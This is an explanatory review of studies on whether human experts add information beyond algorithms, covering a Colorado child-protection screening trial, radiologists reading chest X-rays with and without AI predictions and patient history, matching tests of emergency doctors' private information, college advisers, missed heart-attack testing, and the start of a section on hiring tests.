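Workers could already look up the family's history, so a summary of it should have told them little new. Grimon and Mills think it helped by saving attention. Family records are long and disorganised, and a team has only about 20 minutes for each report. A team that does not have to piece the history together can spend more of that time on the new allegation and what it means for this family.

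This may explain why the score helped despite its heavy overlap with information available to the workers. In the model by Amin and colleagues described earlier, overlap makes a prediction less useful because the person already knows the information behind it. But workers don't yet know what is in a file they haven't had time to read, so a score based on that file can still help them.

The notes that teams took during their discussions offer some evidence of what the teams focused on. Grimon and Mills sorted the notes into 131 topics and tested whether a model could use them to predict if a team had access to the score. The model was only slightly better than guessing, with an area under the curve of about 0.55, so the discussions changed, but not by much.

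They then counted particular words. The share of cases that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent (p = 0.059), and the share with words about time and urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from 65 to 69 percent (p = 0.039). The increase in words about time occurred among children with medium and high scores, who usually had a history to compare with the new allegation.

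One would expect these changes if teams were relating the allegation to the family's past. But the researchers chose the word groups with that explanation in mind, and someone can write "prior" without thinking harder about the case. The discussions also didn't get shorter, so any saving must have been in how teams used the time.

Better evidence for the attention explanation is that the score reduced harm in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, but made almost no difference in simpler ones. Grimon and Mills acknowledge, however, that displaying any score at all might have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

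### What the score would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions, because that would have broken state law. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, using the children whose teams did not see a score. They ranked these children by score and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30 percent, about the same share as the teams investigated. They then had to work out what would have happened to each child.

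| | Score would investigate | Score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the actual outcome | Assume the child would have done just as well without a visit |
| Team did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from a visit | Use the actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right favours the algorithm because it treats every visit the algorithm would have cancelled as useless. For the bottom left, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits for a visit. Even with the favourable assumption, teams with the score did better than the algorithm unless a visit reduced harm by more than about one standard deviation, which would be about twice the difference between children who enter foster care and those who do not.

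Grimon and Mills describe the result as complementarity, although the difference between the teams and the algorithm's best case was not statistically significant. The trial gives fairly good evidence that teams did better with the score than without it. The evidence that they also did better than the score alone is weaker, but the true difference is probably larger than the estimate because the best case rests on an assumption generous to the algorithm.

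The method also assumes that a visit reduces harm equally for every child, except that harm cannot fall below its minimum. If visits help high scorers less, as the researchers' explanation of the trial suggests, the algorithm alone would do worse than they estimated. The comparison applies only to this score, and an algorithm that also received the caller's account might make quite different choices.

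They also considered a more modest policy that would require teams with the score to investigate more of the highest scorers. Children who scored 20 but whom teams did not investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had no score, and about 0.1 above when they had it. Teams with the score apparently already caught most of the children this policy would target, though the p-value for the difference is 0.07.

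### Disparities in the Colorado trial

Using the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams investigated without it. This result is more reliable than the estimate of harm, because it depends only on the children's scores and the number of investigations. As in Allegheny, leaving the decision to people kept the algorithm from widening some gaps between groups.

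The researchers also report that the score almost eliminated a racial disparity in teams' decisions. Without it, teams investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores. The difference was 60 percentage points in the article's text but 43 in its main regression.

That finding needs a lot of caution, because the trial included only 170 Black children and some groups in the comparison had as few as 23. In the preregistered analysis, which used the full range of scores, the gap in investigation rates fell by an estimated 13 points, but the standard error was 11 and the change was not significant.

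The evidence on disparities in harm is also weaker than it once appeared. Before the score, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families came to more harm than others. Black children seemed to as well, though this is less certain. The estimates suggest that the score reduced these gaps by 55 to 82 percent. Earlier versions of the article reported that the reductions were highly significant when tested together, but a statistical software command had mishandled the calculation. In the corrected version, none of the four reductions is significant. Grimon and Mills are more confident that the score did not widen the gaps by ethnicity, sex and income.

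## Chest X-rays: radiologists with and without the patient's history

Researchers can test whether private information helps radiologists read chest X-rays by withholding it. Studies of bail and child protection have to infer whether it helped, because researchers cannot remove what a judge learned in the courtroom. Radiologists normally read an X-ray together with the patient's clinical history, which includes the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Many algorithms receive only the image. The history is then private information, even though it is written down and someone could add it to an algorithm's inputs.

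A patient's history can change what an X-ray means. A cloudy patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is a likely explanation. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured separately what radiologists gain from the patient's history and from an algorithm's prediction. The study first appeared in 2023 and was last updated in August 2026. The 227 participants were professional radiologists, most of them from companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They read X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the history, with the prediction, or with both.

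The predictions came from CheXpert, an image classifier published in 2019 that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to give a probability for each of several findings. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at 50 X-rays with its output.

The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists assessed 15 patients in each condition and never saw the same patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier one. In the third, the remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the algorithm's prediction and then again with it. The repeated readings show how the prediction changes a radiologist's opinion of the same patient. The two-week break seems to have worked, because seeing a prediction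 in an earlier session did not move radiologists' later answers closer to it.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors tend to order further tests only when a radiologist reports something, which is another case of selective labels. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, to read every X-ray along with the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the probabilities they gave averaged above 50 percent. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with this panel, which may sometimes be wrong.

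### History helped a little, and the algorithm did not

The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or centre of the chest. The table shows the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which counts as 0 or 100 percent. A smaller gap is better.

| | Without the prediction | With the prediction |
|---|---|---|
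| Without the history | 22.6 points | 22.9 points |
| With the history | 21.7 points | 22.1 points |

The history alone reduced the gap by 0.9 points, or 4 percent. The prediction alone increased it by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Having one did not detectably change the effect of the other.

The algorithm's failure to help is surprising, because it ranked patients more accurately than 78 percent of the radiologists, with an area under the curve of 0.85. The radiologists did use its predictions, moving their own probabilities about 18 percent closer to them. Statistically combining the algorithm's prediction with the assessment of a radiologist who had seen the history but not the prediction raised the area under the curve to 0.88.

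Some of these results depend on whose judgments serve as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with other participants who had seen the history, the algorithm beat only 43 percent of the radiologists, and the benefit of the history rose to 1.4 points. That benefit disappeared when the replacements had not seen the history.

We would expect this pattern if the history contains real information, because people without it set a worse standard, but also if the history merely led everyone to the same guess. If the doctor's note asks about pneumonia, participants and specialists may both lean towards pneumonia whether or not the patient has it. The benefit was also smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when the panel's verdict was clear. The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that the history makes radiologists slightly more accurate.

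A larger collection of readings suggests a similarly small effect. *CheXthought* (2026) compared readers of the same image across 25,666 images. Those who referred to the clinical context in their reasoning were 1.38 percentage points more accurate on average. Readers chose whether to mention the context, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. The difference in accuracy was largest for conditions such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, which the referring doctor often names or strongly implies in the note.

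### Where the prediction helped and where it hurt

Seeing the algorithm's prediction barely changed radiologists' accuracy on average, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the algorithm gave a finding a probability below 20 percent, and when they had been unsure beforehand. They became less accurate when it gave a mid-range probability, and when they had already been confident that the finding was absent.

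Someone who uses information correctly should not get worse, on average, by receiving more of it. A prediction that adds nothing can simply be ignored. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the repeated readings:

log(final odds) = b × log(algorithm's factor) + d × log(own odds)

The radiologist's own odds are the odds they give before seeing the algorithm's prediction. The algorithm's factor is the number by which its prediction multiplies those odds. A radiologist who combines the two correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and uses a factor that accounts for what they have already seen in the image.

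The radiologists gave the algorithm too little weight, with an estimated b of 0.26 against a d of 0.88. They also wrongly treated its output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues assumed this double-counting in their model, and this study provides evidence that trained professionals do it.

### Counting the same shadow twice

Suppose a patient has a 20 percent chance of having a condition, or odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist notices a shadow on the X-ray that multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them even and raises the probability to 50 percent. The algorithm has detected only the same shadow and also gives 50 percent. Its estimate adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 50 percent. A radiologist who treats the estimate as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again and arrives at 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

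Giving the algorithm too little weight reduces this mistake. With a weight of 0.26, the radiologist multiplies the odds by about 1.4 instead of 4 the second time, and ends at 59 percent. In this example, persuading radiologists to trust the algorithm more would make them less accurate unless they also learned to allow for the overlap.

Double-counting can also move someone in the wrong direction. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the condition. The shadow appears in 160 of the 200 and in 160 of the 800 healthy patients, so half of the people with a shadow are ill. The algorithm divides the people with shadows into two groups:

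| Algorithm's output | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 80 |
| 33% | 40 | 80 |

Everyone without a shadow gets an output of about 6 percent, so an output of 33 percent is high for patients overall. A radiologist who has seen a shadow should still lower the probability from 50 to 33 percent. But a radiologist who treats the output as independent of the shadow compares it with the 20 percent that applies to all patients, and so takes it as further evidence of illness.

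| What the radiologist does with an output of 33% | Radiologist's final probability |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% |
| Combines it correctly | 33% |
| Allows for the overlap but gives it a weight of 0.26 | 46% |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 67% |
| Treats it as independent, with a weight of 0.26 | 54% |

The third row shows why underweighting the prediction cannot do harm by itself. The radiologist moves only part of the way from their own estimate to the correct one. If that is enough to change their decision, moving the whole way would have changed it too. They miss some of the prediction's benefit, but on average their decisions are no worse than they would have been without it. This holds as long as they give their own reading its full weight, and the estimated weight of 0.88 is close to that. The last two rows show that double-counting can do harm, because the radiologist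 ends up further from the correct answer than they would have been without the algorithm.

The real readings show the same pattern. When the algorithm's output was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities than those who did not. Combining the information correctly would have lowered their probabilities on average. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated, for each reading, how far a double-counter would move and how far the evidence justified moving:

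| What a double-counter would do | Share of readings | Actual effect of seeing the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Move in the right direction, and no further than justified | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer to the panel |
| Move in the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| Move in the wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

The average effect was close to zero because these three effects, weighted by their shares, almost cancel out. The fitted model predicts the direction of all three but underestimates their size, so the two errors may not fully explain what the radiologists did.

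### Who should read which X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues then used the algorithm's output to decide whether each case should go to the algorithm alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. Their rule minimises the cost of mistakes plus $10 for each patient whose X-ray a radiologist reads. They counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, roughly the trade-off implied by the radiologists' own decisions.

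For cloudy areas in the lungs, the algorithm should decide almost every case if missing a cloudy area costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51 percent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the algorithm's prediction. The version of the rule with the fewest costly mistakes would also save about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray without help.

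Few cases go to radiologists who see the algorithm's prediction, because either the algorithm alone or radiologists without the prediction usually do better. When the algorithm's output is close to zero, seeing it makes radiologists more accurate, but the algorithm alone is still more accurate and costs nothing to run. When the output is in the middle, radiologists are more accurate than the algorithm, but they do best without seeing its prediction.

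The rule would be very different if radiologists combined the information correctly, because they would then have no reason to work without the prediction. In that case, if a missed finding cost $10,000, the algorithm alone would decide 21 percent of cases, and radiologists who could see its output would decide the rest. The case for separating people and algorithms therefore depends on mistakes that training might reduce, although the experiment did not test training.

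The exact shares also depend on a classifier from 2019. A more accurate one would probably handle more cases, but radiologists could still double-count its output because it would be based on the same image they see. The rule also covers only one finding at a time. If the algorithm can determine whether a lung is cloudy but a radiologist still has to look for broken ribs, the hospital saves less time than calculated.

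### From the experiment to the hospital

The participants agreed with the panel about as often as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the same X-rays did, and bonuses for accuracy made no detectable difference. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to explain the results. But the X-rays came from past cases, so a mistake could not hurt anyone or lead to a lawsuit. None of the patients had earlier X-rays for comparison. The radiologists entered probabilities instead of writing a report, and they had at most a few sessions to get used to the algorithm.

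In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the experiment using yes-or-no answers on 15 findings. Average accuracy rose from 90.1 percent without the algorithm to 90.6 percent with it. Radiologists who were less accurate without the algorithm tended to gain more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more, perhaps because they knew when they needed help. This last result is less certain because it was not statistically significant with another common measure of how well confidence matches accuracy.

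Longer experience with a tool can change how often people defer to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a hospital system that introduced an approved algorithm for finding blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12 percent by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right or stopped checking them as carefully, and it isn't yet clear from the data which. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the algorithm's introduction.

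Recent studies disagree about whether AI tools make chest X-ray readings more accurate. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a test of four commercial systems that saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per case but increased false positives and did not improve accuracy. By contrast, *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* found that AI assistance helped both junior radiographers and qualified radiologists detect a collapsed lung. That study covers a single condition, and an algorithm may well help with some conditions and not others.

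Specialists reading the same X-ray can miss the same things, so a CT scan is a better standard for judging X-ray readings. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) used CT scans to check how a commercial algorithm and an emergency physician read the X-rays of 920 emergency patients. The two made partly different errors, and combining their separate findings caught more abnormalities but also raised more false alarms. The study had only one physician, who never saw the algorithm's results, so it doesn't show that a doctor would use them well.

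Even a useful prediction may not change what happens to patients. *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, a news release from UCLH BRC, a London hospital research centre, reports on a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts. An algorithm flagged abnormal X-rays so that radiologists could read them sooner, but the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly. The trial left the rest of the patients' care unchanged, and reading the X-ray is only one step towards a diagnosis.

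### Giving the history to the algorithm

If the history helps radiologists, it may help the algorithm too. Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi (2025), in *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification*, built a classifier that uses the reason for the X-ray and the patient's vital signs as well as the images. It outperformed earlier models on standard tests, but it also combined several views of the chest, so the history accounts for only part of the gain. The correct answers in these tests came from reports by radiologists who could read the same reason for the X-ray. This raises the earlier worry about the panel, because a model can score well by learning what radiologists tend to write when a doctor asks about pneumonia.

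Image-only algorithms may already use some of the history indirectly. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) found signs that part of their measured accuracy comes from inferring things the doctor already knows, although some cases may just have been harder to read. If the algorithms do infer some of the history, a radiologist who knows it shares more than the image with them, and so has more information to double-count. Giving the algorithm the full history would increase this overlap.

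General-purpose models can read the patient's history as ordinary text. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models on 240 X-rays, each to be given one of 12 labels. The models saw the image alone, with a true or false account of why the doctor had ordered it, or with a true or false version of an earlier report. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three well-known models, which newer versions have since replaced.

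| Model | Image alone | True reason | False reason | True earlier report | False earlier report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4 | 37.1 | 27.9 | 41.2 | 15.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2 | 31.7 | 20.4 | 35.0 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3 | 30.8 | 25.8 | 34.2 | 21.7 |

The true reason improved accuracy for eight of the ten models, so they can benefit from a patient's history. But among X-rays that a model had labelled correctly from the image alone, false text led to a wrong answer in 46 to 78 percent of cases on average, depending on the kind of text. About three quarters of those wrong answers matched what the false text implied.

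Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, found a similar reliance on text when models classified X-rays as normal or abnormal. GPT-5 was right 83 percent of the time when given the image and its matching text, but 18 percent of the time when the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Swapping the image instead barely changed its accuracy.

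Following the text was not unreasonable, since GPT-5 scored 83 percent from the text alone and 67 percent from the image alone, and it was not told that the text had been switched. It is more worrying that GPT-5 did no better with both the image and the text than with the text alone. The radiologists did not gain from a second source of information either, though unlike GPT-5 they double-counted the image.

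## Emergency departments: testing whether doctors know more than the record

Researchers can withhold a patient's written history from an emergency doctor in an experiment, but not what the doctor learns by talking to the patient and examining them. An outsider judging the decision later has only the record, the decision and the outcome. Alur and colleagues showed in 2023 that these can be enough to detect that doctors used information outside the record, even without identifying that information.

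### Swapping decisions between matching patients

If two patients have identical records and a doctor admits one to hospital and sends the other home, the doctor has either noticed a difference between them or chosen arbitrarily. Over many such pairs, arbitrary choices would be right about half the time.

The researchers therefore pair up patients with matching records and, in effect, toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, they swap the doctors' decisions for the two patients but not the outcomes. They count the errors in the shuffled data, then repeat the procedure 1,000 times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled ones, the doctors probably knew something that isn't in the record.

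Most pairs do not affect this comparison. In the table, A and B have identical records, and an error means admitting someone who did not need hospital care or sending home someone who did.

| Doctor's decision | Who needed hospital care | Errors | Errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits both | Only A | 1 | 1 |
| Admits only A | Both | 1 | 1 |
| Admits only A | Only A | 0 | 2 |
| Admits only A | Only B | 2 | 0 |

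A swap changes the number of errors only when the decisions and the outcomes both differ within a pair. Suppose there are ten such pairs, and the doctor is right in nine. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely results. The doctor would be right in exactly nine pairs in ten of those results, and in all ten pairs in one. A doctor who was guessing would therefore do at least as well 11 times in 1,024, or about 1.1 percent of the time.

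When the doctor gets one of these pairs wrong, the mistake is always one missed patient and one unnecessary admission, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse a miss is. A very cautious doctor can also pass the test, although one who admits nearly everyone will leave few pairs to compare. The test therefore avoids the problem of cutoffs that made judges and risk scores so hard to compare.

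Passing the test requires using the information correctly. A doctor who drew the opposite conclusion from it might be right in only one pair out of ten, and would fail because the test counts only an unusually low number of errors as expertise.

### Patients with bleeding in the gut

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They treated the emergency doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient needed hospital care. They counted patients as needing it if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of going home. About 42 percent of patients met at least one of these criteria.

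The researchers matched patients on the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, the risk score described at the start. The score runs from 0 to 23, and according to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

| Pairs compared | Pairs in which decisions and outcomes both differed | Doctors right | Doctors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | 2 |
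| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | 2 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | 4 |

In the first 1,000 pairs, all exact matches, the doctors were right 42 times out of 44. Someone guessing by coin toss would do as well less than once in a billion attempts. No algorithm limited to these nine inputs could have made the same distinctions.

Yet the doctors were not especially accurate. The next table compares them with simple rules that admit everyone above a given score.

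| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed care | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The guideline rule, which is to admit patients who score above 1, was right more often than the doctors, even though the doctors had information that the rule did not use. But much of the rule's advantage comes from admitting fewer people. With a cutoff of 0, the rule admits about as many patients as the doctors did and is about as accurate as they were.

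### What the doctors may have known

The doctors may have asked about medication. Blood thinners can make bleeding worse, but the score doesn't include them, and a patient who has rarely seen a doctor may have no record of taking them.

Some of the extra information doctors used may have been in the record. The score reduces haemoglobin to a six-point scale and pulse to two categories, so patients with the same inputs can have different measurements. A doctor who read the exact figures would appear to have private information, although a better algorithm could use them too. Alur and colleagues found similar results when they defined the inputs in other ways. Still, passing the test shows only that doctors used something beyond the inputs the researchers matched on, and the hospital can have much more than that on file.

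The outcome may also favour the doctors. Only an admitted patient can have an urgent procedure in hospital. If a doctor sends someone home and the bleeding stops by itself, the patient counts as not needing care, even if a specialist would have operated on them in hospital. Doctors who admitted patients at random could therefore look right more than half the time. Alur and colleagues note, however, that a separate specialist usually decides on the procedure, and that counting readmissions catches patients whom doctors wrongly sent home. If the doctors had no private information, admission would have to multiply the odds of a recorded bad outcome by about 21 to produce a result of 42 to 2. That seems too large an effect for this bias to explain the whole result, but it may explain part of it.

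Inexact matches can also cause errors. If one patient has a slightly worse recorded result and the doctor responds to it, the doctor's response can look like evidence of private information. In the largest comparison, 265 of the 1,808 pairs did not match exactly. The conclusion does not depend on them, because the 1,000 exact pairs already gave a clear result. But exact matches quickly become scarce as the number of recorded facts grows.

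### Groups that algorithms cannot tell apart

The matching test shows that doctors add something on average, but it doesn't show which patients a hospital should ask them about. Even with only nine inputs, a sample of 2,893 of these patients had 669 different records, and most of those records belonged to only a few patients each. Alur and colleagues therefore looked for larger groups in their 2024 study of the same patients.

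They first choose a set of algorithms that the hospital could realistically use. They then divide the patients into groups within which none of those algorithms can usefully predict who needs care, even though the patients' records may differ. Formally, the covariance between each algorithm's predictions and the outcome, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, must be close to zero within each group.

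Within each group, the researchers fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the doctor's decision. They prove that

error using the doctor + 4 × (covariance of decision and outcome)² ≤ error of any algorithm in the set + 2α,

where error means average squared error and α is the largest covariance they allowed any algorithm to keep.

For example, suppose 50 of 100 patients need hospital care, and the algorithms can do no better than give each patient a 50 percent chance. The average squared error is then 0.25. A doctor admits 50 patients, 40 of whom need care. Predicting 80 percent for the patients the doctor admits and 20 percent for the rest lowers the error to 0.16. The covariance between the doctor's decisions and the outcomes is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15, and four times its square is 0.09, which equals the reduction in error. If the decisions were unrelated to the outcomes,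 the covariance would be zero and the decisions would not change the predictions.

For the bleeding patients, the researchers chose decision trees with up to three yes-or-no questions in a row, which sorted the patients into seven groups. The doctors' decisions still helped predict outcomes within groups, but the overall benefit was small. On 724 patients kept aside for testing, using the decisions lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement.

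A hospital could also use the groups to decide which cases to refer to a doctor. For each group, it could admit everyone, send everyone home or defer to the doctor. One such policy deferred to doctors on a single group and decided the other 86 percent of cases automatically. It admitted 97.4 percent of the patients who needed care. It also admitted 53.6 percent of those who did not, while the doctors admitted 77.0 percent of the patients who did not need care.

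Most of that reduction probably comes from being less cautious. Admitting everyone with a score above 2, with no doctor involved, produces figures of about 97 and 57 percent. The researchers also compared the possible policies on the same 724 patients, which tends to make the best ones look better than they are. They warn that this policy may be unsuitable for real use because guidelines call for admitting at least 99 percent of patients who need care.

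### When every algorithm agrees

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) tried the method on 500 chest X-rays. They compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung, using the majority verdict of five other radiologists as the correct answer. The radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well overall. In 148 cases (29.6 percent), all eight algorithms reported a collapse, but the radiologists disagreed about some of them.

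Because the algorithms gave the same answer for all 148, their answers had no correlation with the panel's verdicts within this group. The radiologists' answers did have one, and on this measure the radiologists outperformed every algorithm. The published rates imply the following numbers of mistakes:

| Who decides | Collapses missed, of 106 | False alarms, of 42 | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
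| Any of the algorithms | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 17 | 24 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 29 | 22 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 7 | 34 | 41 |

Handing these cases to a radiologist would barely reduce the number of mistakes, and might increase it. When the first radiologist saw no collapse, the panel still found a collapse in 17 of 35 cases. The radiologist's opinion lowers the chance of a collapse from 72 percent to 49 percent, which justifies checking again but is a poor reason to overrule eight algorithms outright.

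The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they must have read the same image differently from the algorithms. This method cannot distinguish a different reading of the same image from private information.

In another of the paper's experiments, volunteers did have information that the algorithms lacked. They looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. The algorithms received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best group of volunteers was right 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for a model built from decision trees. But the volunteers' guesses helped to predict success among teams that the model could not tell apart.

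### College advisers who change the outcome

Many experts act to change what happens, whereas a doctor's guess about whether a lung has collapsed does not affect the lung. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the swapping test for college advisers at Georgia State University. The advisers were taking part in a randomised trial of intensive advising, in which software flagged students at risk. Over six years, the programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percent.

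Five advisers had recorded which of 20 actions they took at each meeting, such as correcting a student's timetable. The researchers paired students with similar records and swapped the recorded actions between them. A positive result is harder to interpret here because the actions themselves can affect outcomes. If advisers chose students for tutoring by lottery and the tutoring worked, tutored students would do better than others with matching records. The test would detect that relationship even though the advisers knew nothing beyond the records. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records, actions and outcomes alone cannot show whether an adviser used private information to choose an action that helped.

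Helpful actions may even be associated with bad outcomes. One adviser asked a student who had no permanent home to make an appointment. That student might get worse grades than a similar student with a settled home, even if the appointment helped. The researchers therefore looked for associations with both better and worse outcomes.

The results were significant for five of the 20 actions. Students were more likely to average at least 3.5 that term if their advisers helped them develop a degree plan, and less likely to if their advisers asked them to make an appointment, corrected their timetable or warned them about their progress. Students who received a recommended timetable were more likely to enrol for the next term.

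These five actions made up 67 percent of those the advisers took, so the researchers estimate that about two thirds plausibly drew on private information. That estimate is generous because it counts every use of an action that passed the test, and the test detects common actions more easily than rare ones. The matching was also approximate and used facts from when the students enrolled, such as their high-school grades, so an adviser who just looked up last term's college grades could seem to have private information.

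The advisers' notes are better evidence. One adviser arranged a student's classes close together because a health condition made walking difficult, which is information an early-warning system would be unlikely to have. But the notes also include more ordinary explanations. Of the 166 reasons the researchers counted for asking a student to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, typically a missed or unbooked appointment, which a university could record. Other students had asked for help with next term's timetable, and they probably meant to come back anyway.

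All these methods infer what people know from what they do. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly treats people's unaided decisions as an approximate summary of the information they use. If a doctor hears that a patient takes blood thinners but ignores it, the decision will not reflect that fact. A negative result therefore does not show that there was nothing worth recording.

### Patients whom doctors did not test for a heart attack

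Doctors can also overlook facts that are in the record. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital to see whether doctors were testing the right patients for a blocked heart artery. The tests are expensive and some are risky. Doctors ordered them after only 2.9 percent of visits.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on 16,405 recorded characteristics to predict which tests would lead to treatment. It is practically impossible to find pairs of patients who match on that many characteristics, so they used the model to identify groups in which doctors might be making mistakes, then looked at what happened to those patients.

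Unnecessary tests are the easier mistake to check, because their results are recorded. Tests of patients with low predicted risk rarely found blockages. They should have found more if doctors had good reasons for testing that weren't in the record. Among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, testing cost about $1.35 million for each year of life it saved.

Decisions not to test are harder to judge, because an untested patient has no result. Doctors tested only 38 percent of the patients in the highest-risk group, but they often had good reasons not to test the others. The model implied that testing the remaining high-risk patients would find ten times as many blockages as the doctors had found, which is implausible. Doctors had information the model lacked, including electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are quick recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers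 added ECGs for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

The researchers then checked whether such reasons could justify all the missing tests.

| Possible reason for not testing | What we would expect if it were true | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor could see that the patient was safe | Fewer than 2% would die or have serious heart trouble within 30 days | 8.3% did in the two riskiest of ten groups |
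| The doctor saw the danger but thought the patient too frail for treatment | The patient would still have an ECG, so those without one would be safe | 4.3% of the riskiest patients without an ECG died or had serious heart trouble |
| Testing would not have helped | High-risk patients would do no better on shifts that tested more | About 2.5 percentage points fewer died within a year on the shifts that tested most |

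The 2 percent figure is the level of risk at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test. Apart from deaths, the researchers could count only problems that brought patients back to the same hospital system, so the true rates may be higher. The comparison between shifts is the most direct evidence, because when a patient arrives is largely due to chance. The comparison assumes that patients are similar across shifts, and they mostly were on the characteristics the researchers could check.

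Together, these checks are strong evidence that doctors missed some patients who needed testing. The number of missed tests is much less certain, ranging from 16 to nearly 100 percent of the number doctors carried out, depending on the assumptions.

Doctors seem to have used too little of the record. A model with 49 variables best predicted whom they would test, whereas the best comparable model of actual risk used 224. Doctors gave too much weight to obvious symptoms and too little to earlier laboratory results and vital signs. At the same predicted risk, they were 16 percentage points more likely to test a patient who complained of chest pain.

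The doctors made these mistakes with recorded facts even though they made good use of information the model didn't have, such as the ECG. Replacing them with the model would have lost that information, but telling them to order fewer tests would not have corrected the mistakes. The shifts that tested least tested only 5.8 percent of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3 percent on the shifts that tested most. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest giving doctors the model's prediction during the visit, so that they can combine it with what they see.

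## Hiring: test scores, managers' exceptions and interviews

Emergency doctors pick up private information while treating a patient, whereas employers hold interviews to look for it. The interviewer usually already has a résumé, and perhaps a test score, and hopes that a conversation will reveal something they don't show. It is hard to find out whether it does, because hiring has a severe selective labels problem. Employers rarely learn how well the people they rejected would have done.

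### A job test that managers could overrule

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test asked about skills, personality and situations at work. The company that sold it based its formula on how past workers' answers related to their later performance. The formula rated 48 percent of applicants green, 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

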